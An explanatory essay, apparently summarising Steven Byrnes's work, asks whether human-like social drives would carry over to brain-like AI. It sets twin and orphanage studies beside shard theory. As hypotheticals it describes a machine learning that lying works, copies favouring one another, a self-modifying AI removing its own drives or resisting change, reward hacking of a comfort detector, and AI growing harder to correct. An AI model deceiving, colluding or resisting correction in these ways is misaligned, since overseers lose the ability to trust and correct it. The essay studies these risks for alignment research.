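Suppose the brain in the hospital pharmacy hates confusion and is proud of explaining things clearly. It has found last week's dosing error, which nobody else will discover.

The brain enjoys tracing the error to two drugs with similar labels. Altering the record would mislead the next reader about what happened, and the brain imagines how the clear thinkers it admires would see that. Suppose this lowers the value of hiding the error by 6. Sharing the explanation adds 4 to the value of reporting it, and annoying the manager subtracts 2. Reporting is worth 2 in total, so the brain reports the error.

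The manager thanks the brain and asks it not to bring the matter up again. But it has noticed that the same labels caused two earlier mistakes, including one of hers, and it raises this with her on Tuesday, on Wednesday and in front of the staff on Thursday.

It behaves this way only if its love of understanding has become pride in helping people understand. If that change didn't happen during training, the brain would still take great pleasure in tracing the error to the labels, but it would then keep the explanation to itself and alter the record, as the curious brain did.

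## Whether human drives would stay human in an artificial life

A designer who gives an artificial brain sympathy or pride hopes these drives will produce the same motives as they do in people. But Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* points out that human social drives have only ever operated in creatures that grow up in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed. How much this matters depends on how far the drives determine what an adult wants.

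### Three accounts of adult values

Byrnes holds that all human desires, including the ones we seem to get from other people, grow out of innate drives. Teenagers take up skateboarding, for example, because they admire skateboarders, and admiration is innate. In the discussion under *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he argues that every movement or ideology appeals to something people already find motivating, such as compassion, spite or the wish for power, which would explain why nobody campaigns for trees to have an even number of leaves.

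Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published in 2022, puts more weight on a person's experiences. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone who finds a friend's smile rewarding. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or telling a joke. The next time the friend is nearby, this "friendship-shard" pushes the person towards spending time with him. Two people with identical drives could therefore end up with quite different values if they had different friends.

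*Shard Theory* compares the idea with psychology and neuroscience, and finds that it resembles known kinds of learning such as conditioning but leaves out top-down influences. For example, a child who loves a certain juice may stop liking it as soon as her mother says it has made her brother ill. Her understanding of the juice has changed, though she has never had a bad experience with it.

On the third account, adult values are mostly cultural. One of Byrnes's readers argued that utilitarian compassion for all suffering creatures would have seemed alien to almost everyone before the 18th century. People lived beside slaves for thousands of years without objecting, though they presumably had the same drives we do. He thinks philosophers reasoned their way to wider compassion and their readers gradually came to feel it. An AI that absorbed our culture could do the same, and he would rather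 have the language model Claude Opus rule the world than a randomly chosen human.

Byrnes replied that language models absorb culture by predicting text, whereas people absorb it because they want to, especially from people of high status. A brain-like machine without the drives that make people want this could know our culture thoroughly and not care about it, much as a sociopath can explain honour without valuing it. If imitation shaped what an AI wanted, it might still come to share our values just by growing up among us. Byrnes thinks imitation does this in today's language models, but he doesn't expect it to in a brain-like machine.

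### What twins can tell us

Twin studies can separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing. Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins are no more closely related than other siblings. As Barlow (2019) explains, researchers infer a genetic effect when identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, and an effect of the shared environment when both kinds of twins are strongly alike. If *i* is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and *f* is the correlation between fraternal twins, the simplest calculation is:

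A = 2(i − f)

C = 2f − i

E = 1 − i

A is the share of the variation that comes from genes, C is the share from growing up in the same home, and E is everything else, including luck and errors of measurement. Some made-up correlations show how it works:

| Case | i | f | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The home makes no difference | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The home matters a lot | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
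| Genes act in combination | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.50 |

The last row is impossible if taken literally, since no influence can explain a negative share of the variation. A negative estimate can arise when a trait depends on particular pairs of genes, because fraternal twins share only about a quarter of those pairs.

Barlow cites a 2015 review by Polderman and colleagues, which combined 2,748 publications on 17,804 traits. On average, genes accounted for about half the variation, and most of the rest came from experiences that twins didn't share. For adult personality, Byrnes concludes in *Heritability* that the effect of the shared environment is close to zero. The Association for Psychological Science likewise reports nearly the same correlations for identical twins raised together and those raised apart.

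These results are discouraging for a developer who hopes a good upbringing can make up for bad drives. Another of Byrnes's readers suggested treating the reward function as a starting point and teaching an AI its values by talking to it, as parents do. Byrnes answered that parents have much less influence on adult personality than this assumes. He agrees that a good reward function needs a suitable training environment, but thinks no environment could make up for a bad reward function.

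There is also evidence against a large role for genes. A 1998 adoption study by Robert Plomin and colleagues, highlighted in Joseph's *The Lost Study* (2013), found no genetic relationship in personality between birth parents and the 240 children they had given up. If genes explained half the variation and their effects simply added up, the correlation between parent and child should be about 0.25. Byrnes thinks personality depends heavily on combinations of genes, which parents pass on less reliably. If only pairs mattered, the expected correlation would be about 0.125, and if only triples mattered, about 0.06. A sample of 240 has a margin of error of roughly 0.13, so the study could easily miss either. It is therefore evidence against a large additive effect of genes, but not clearly against Byrnes's account.

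Even if the twin results are right, they don't show whether values come from drives or from culture. Moore and Shenk (2016) stress that heritability applies only to variation within a particular group. Genes give nearly everyone two arms, but the heritability of the number of arms is low because most of the variation comes from accidents. Similarly, if everyone in a country disapproves of slavery, there is no variation to measure, whether the attitude came from genes or from school. Byrnes accepts that an identical twin of Nelson Mandela who spent his whole life among the Yanomami of the Amazon would probably have had quite different goals.

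Byrnes cites research showing that family background strongly affects which political party or religion people identify with, but has little effect on how liberal or conservative they are. Culture seems to determine which group people join, and genes help determine how liberal or conservative they are within it.

*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to criticise shard theory as too close to the blank slate. But a commenter pointed out that genes could make people fear death indirectly, by affecting how they learn, even if no gene could locate the concept of death in the brain. Shard theory is compatible with heritable values, as long as genes act through learning.

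Some of what we attribute to a drive may depend on how people treat a child who has it, which is a warning for anyone designing an artificial brain. A baby who craves attention, for example, usually has parents who enjoy giving it. Byrnes retells a thought experiment by the sociologist Christopher Jencks that illustrates the problem. In a society that starves and bullies red-haired children, genes for red hair would appear to lower intelligence, but the same genes would have no such effect in a kinder society.

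### Children without a family

Some children grow up without that response. In the early 2000s, Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began the Bucharest Early Intervention Project with 136 children aged six months to two and a half years who lived in Romanian institutions. The researchers placed half of them, chosen at random, with foster families and left the rest in the usual care. They also followed local children who had always lived with their own families.

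At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of about 81, compared with 73 for those in usual care and 109 for the local children. By three and a half, about half of the foster children had formed a secure attachment to a carer, compared with fewer than a fifth of those in usual care. Around age twelve, children who had started life in an institution showed more callous and unemotional traits than the local children, though foster care reduced the difference among boys.

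Because the researchers assigned the children at random, genes can't plausibly explain the gap between the two institutional groups. Children with ordinary human drives became less attached to other people, and sometimes more callous, when nobody responded to those drives early in life. The study can't show which deprivation caused the harm, since the institutions also gave the children little conversation and little to do.

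These results are compatible with the twin studies. Most families in twin studies provide food, talk and affection, so the remaining differences between homes don't matter much. Byrnes says his rule about parents applies only to reasonably common ways of raising children, and that extreme neglect may well have lifelong effects. An artificial brain's early life would be stranger than life in any family. It needn't be worse than life in an orphanage, because developers could give the brain a patient teacher at all hours, but we can't use twin studies to predict how the brain would turn out.

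### Without a body or a childhood

The lack of a human body would mainly disrupt Sympathy Reward. On Byrnes's theory, we register a friend's pain by faintly feeling something similar ourselves, and a machine that has never had a stomach ache has less experience to draw on. This reliance on our own feelings also makes it harder to leave out the emotions we dislike. A designer could prevent spite by never letting the machine regard anyone as an enemy, but Byrnes worries that a machine without a major human emotion might fail to simulate that emotion in others. He suggests that designers might have to include a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training, unless they can find a workaround that doesn't copy the brain.

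A machine that never got hungry or tired would also lack a natural check on its curiosity.

The Approval Reward drive may develop differently without a childhood. By adulthood a person has had about 200,000 hours of life experience, and Byrnes thinks everyone has tried being dishonest or vain by then and has kept doing whichever of these they found appealing. Children usually try these things while they are still bad at lying. A four-year-old who denies eating a biscuit with crumbs still on her face sees at once that her father disapproves. A machine that first tried lying when it already knew more than its teachers might succeed every time, and so learn from the same drive that lying works.

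### Speed and copies

A machine that thinks 100 times faster than a person could get through 200,000 hours of thought in about twelve weeks, but the people around it wouldn't speed up. Suppose the brain in the hospital pharmacy talks to the retired chief pharmacist for an hour each week. A human trainee on the same schedule would have about 112 waking hours a week to think about her reactions, while the machine would have the equivalent of 16,800. It would have to rely almost entirely on the approval it imagined, and its idea of her could drift a long way before she could correct it. Speed therefore threatens the part of Approval Reward that keeps pride connected to real people.

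Copying a brain could affect both its desire for approval and its sympathy. One of Byrnes's readers feared that thousands of copies might come to want one another's approval instead of ours. Suppose also that a brain sympathizes equally with everyone in its moral circle, including 500 patients and 10,000 copies of itself. The patients then make up less than 5% of that circle, so a small benefit to every copy could outweigh a serious harm to a patient. Excluding the copies would protect the patients, but if the copies can suffer, the brain would be callous towards them.

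Copies also lack the variety that protects human institutions. If one pharmacist in a hundred is callous, the other ninety-nine may notice and object. But a hundred copies of a brain with flawed sympathy would all share the flaw, so none of them is likely to object when a hospital runs them together.

### Self-modification and power

People already protect some of their motives from change. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to start wanting them. He also imagines a man halfway through a long campaign for nuclear disarmament who refuses to attend a meditation workshop because it would leave him at peace with the world as it is. A machine could go much further. For example, it could change its own learning rates, build a successor with different code, or inspect each change to its desires before allowing it.

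This could preserve good motives as easily as bad ones. The outcome would depend on which desires the machine had when it first became able to protect them, and Byrnes thinks that could depend on accidents of training.

A machine that can modify itself is most likely to remove the drives that work by making it uncomfortable. One of Byrnes's readers compared this to a man whose quickest route to work goes through a passage that smells terrible. The man is happy to wear a mask, because he dislikes the smell only when he smells it. In the same way, a machine that only dislikes the pain it feels when patients suffer has a reason to switch off the pain. But if it has come to want the patients to be well next year, it has a reason to keep its sympathy, because losing it would make it less likely to help them. Byrnes thinks the drives he proposes would survive self-modification if they worked at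 all, but he says he hasn't thought about it too carefully.

Great power would remove the fear of exposure that may support human pride, as well as a more selfish reason for getting on with people. A reader argued that over the last 200 years people have usually gained more from trading with others than from robbing them, and that the worst exceptions, such as the colonisation of Africa, happened where no higher authority could punish the culprits. Byrnes agreed. He uses human kindness only to show that kindness is possible and makes no claim about how common it is.

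### When should the brain stop updating its reactions?

Even a brain whose drives worked well at first would go on learning. Byrnes describes two dilemmas that result.

He calls the first the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". A visceral reaction is the immediate sense that something is good or bad. Suppose engineers give the pharmacy brain a detector that labels patients as comfortable or uncomfortable from their faces, and the brain learns its reactions from those labels. This works well until a new drug relaxes patients' facial muscles without relieving their pain. Each dose produces the label "comfortable", which is worth 1. If the brain initially values the drug at 0 and has a learning rate of 0.1, it will value the drug at 0.88 after twenty doses. It may know from the patients' nerves that they are in agony, but it will still like the drug because it learns its reactions from the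 labels. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people or machines aim at it.

The engineers could have switched off this kind of learning before the drug arrived. The brain would then have kept the reactions it learned from ordinary patients, who were usually free of pain when they looked comfortable. But it would still have to learn medical facts, and those can change how its old reactions apply. Suppose it discovers a sedative that lets patients feel everything during an operation but remember nothing afterwards. In its early training, patients without pain also had no bad memories and made no complaints, so it never had to learn which of these mattered. It now has to decide, without the help of new labels, whether a patient on the sedative is comfortable.

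A person in this position would imagine lying on the operating table, find the thought horrible, and keep thinking. Byrnes doesn't know what the machine would do. It might settle on a preference more or less at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace "comfortable" with more precise concepts that it had never learned to care about, and become indifferent to the patients.

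Byrnes thinks we underestimate this danger because we consult our own drives again, without noticing, when we ask whether some strange future would count as "human flourishing". This makes the concept seem to stretch easily to new cases. A machine without those drives would have only the concept. The reader who stressed culture objected that Claude already reasons sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions that come from somewhere. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about this point wrongly.

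### Updating only some of the time

Human compassion may partly avoid the dilemma by updating only in certain situations. To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being called Omega offering him a button. On the first day, pressing it will put a speck of dust in the eye of a distant alien he can never meet and save 100,000 people from catching HIV. He presses it. The offers get worse every day, and by the tenth, pressing the button would destroy a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his wife. He refuses, although nobody would ever find out.

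A machine with a behaviourist reward would have learned from each unpunished press that pressing was good. Byrnes says he differs because he feels bad as soon as he thinks about the aliens. His brain learned to recognise other minds from people who were physically present, and it doesn't unlearn this when they are absent. The reader who raised the point about trade suspected that at least 1% to 5% of people would keep pressing, and Byrnes didn't dispute it.

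He has since decided that he overstated the role of the pause in learning. A pause alone can produce a phobia, such as a fear of garden spiders that persists through thousands of harmless encounters. Kindness also needs a reward that responds to the right thing, in this case the belief that the aliens are happy.

### Should its values stay fixed?

The "value drift dilemma" concerns which values we should let a machine change. If engineers in 1700 had built a powerful brain and fixed its values to match those of respectable people at the time, it might still be defending slavery. Fixed values can also fail when technology changes. If we fix the value "torture is bad" today, a medical brain may later have to decide whether it can test burn treatments on a detailed simulation of a patient. Because the rule came from cases involving bodies, it may forbid useful research or permit something monstrous.

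If engineers let the brain's values change, it can correct moral mistakes like accepting slavery, but it might also one day see nothing wrong with torture. We can't easily tell in advance which changes would be progress. One reader observed that an ancient Egyptian would probably think our morals are bad because we no longer worship Ra.

Byrnes says he spent a long time rejecting one plan because of one half of a dilemma, then the next because of the other half. He now leans towards letting the learning continue and leaving the values open, since human societies already live like that. He would trust the machine to protect what it cares about. His truth-seeking adviser would postpone part of the problem by thinking about strange technologies before anyone used them, but he warns that philosophy alone can upset a mind's concepts.

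The comparison with human societies offers limited reassurance, because human values change over generations and billions of people can object along the way. A machine that thinks 100 times faster than we do could do a century of reflection in a year, without anyone else taking part.

### Would developers choose these drives?

Developers would have some reasons to try. Byrnes finds that people, including some who want AI to advance as fast as possible, readily understand and like the idea of a machine with human-like social drives. He also doubts that restricting how a machine's desires change would make it much less capable, because it could still learn facts and make plans. If he is right, a company wouldn't have to give up much performance for safety.

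Competition pushes in the other direction. Byrnes expects successful machines to become more aggressive, more willing to bend rules and harder to correct, because they will have to get things done while people try to trick them. A purchasing agent that felt sorry for every supplier who described hardship would cost its owner money, and the owner might well ask for a version without that sympathy.

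By his account, the people closest to building a brain-like machine mostly don't share his fears. Even at the Astera Institute, which has a few safety staff, the researchers trying to build brain-like AI don't all agree with him about the risk. Most groups in the field also believe strongly in publishing their ideas and code promptly, so one careful group could show everyone else how to build the learning algorithm, and the others could add whatever drives they liked.

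Byrnes begs his readers not to respond by starting a more responsible company. He says many existing companies, including OpenAI and Astera, began with roughly that intention, and he thinks the extra competition has only made things worse.

What researchers know how to build may determine whether an artificial brain has human drives before anyone makes a deliberate choice. Byrnes thinks a full wiring diagram of a human brain might make it possible to explain human emotions completely, but only with an enormous amount of further work to interpret it. A team that finished the learning algorithm tomorrow could use existing formulas for curiosity, but for sympathy it would have only a few demonstrations on small grids and an untested theory.
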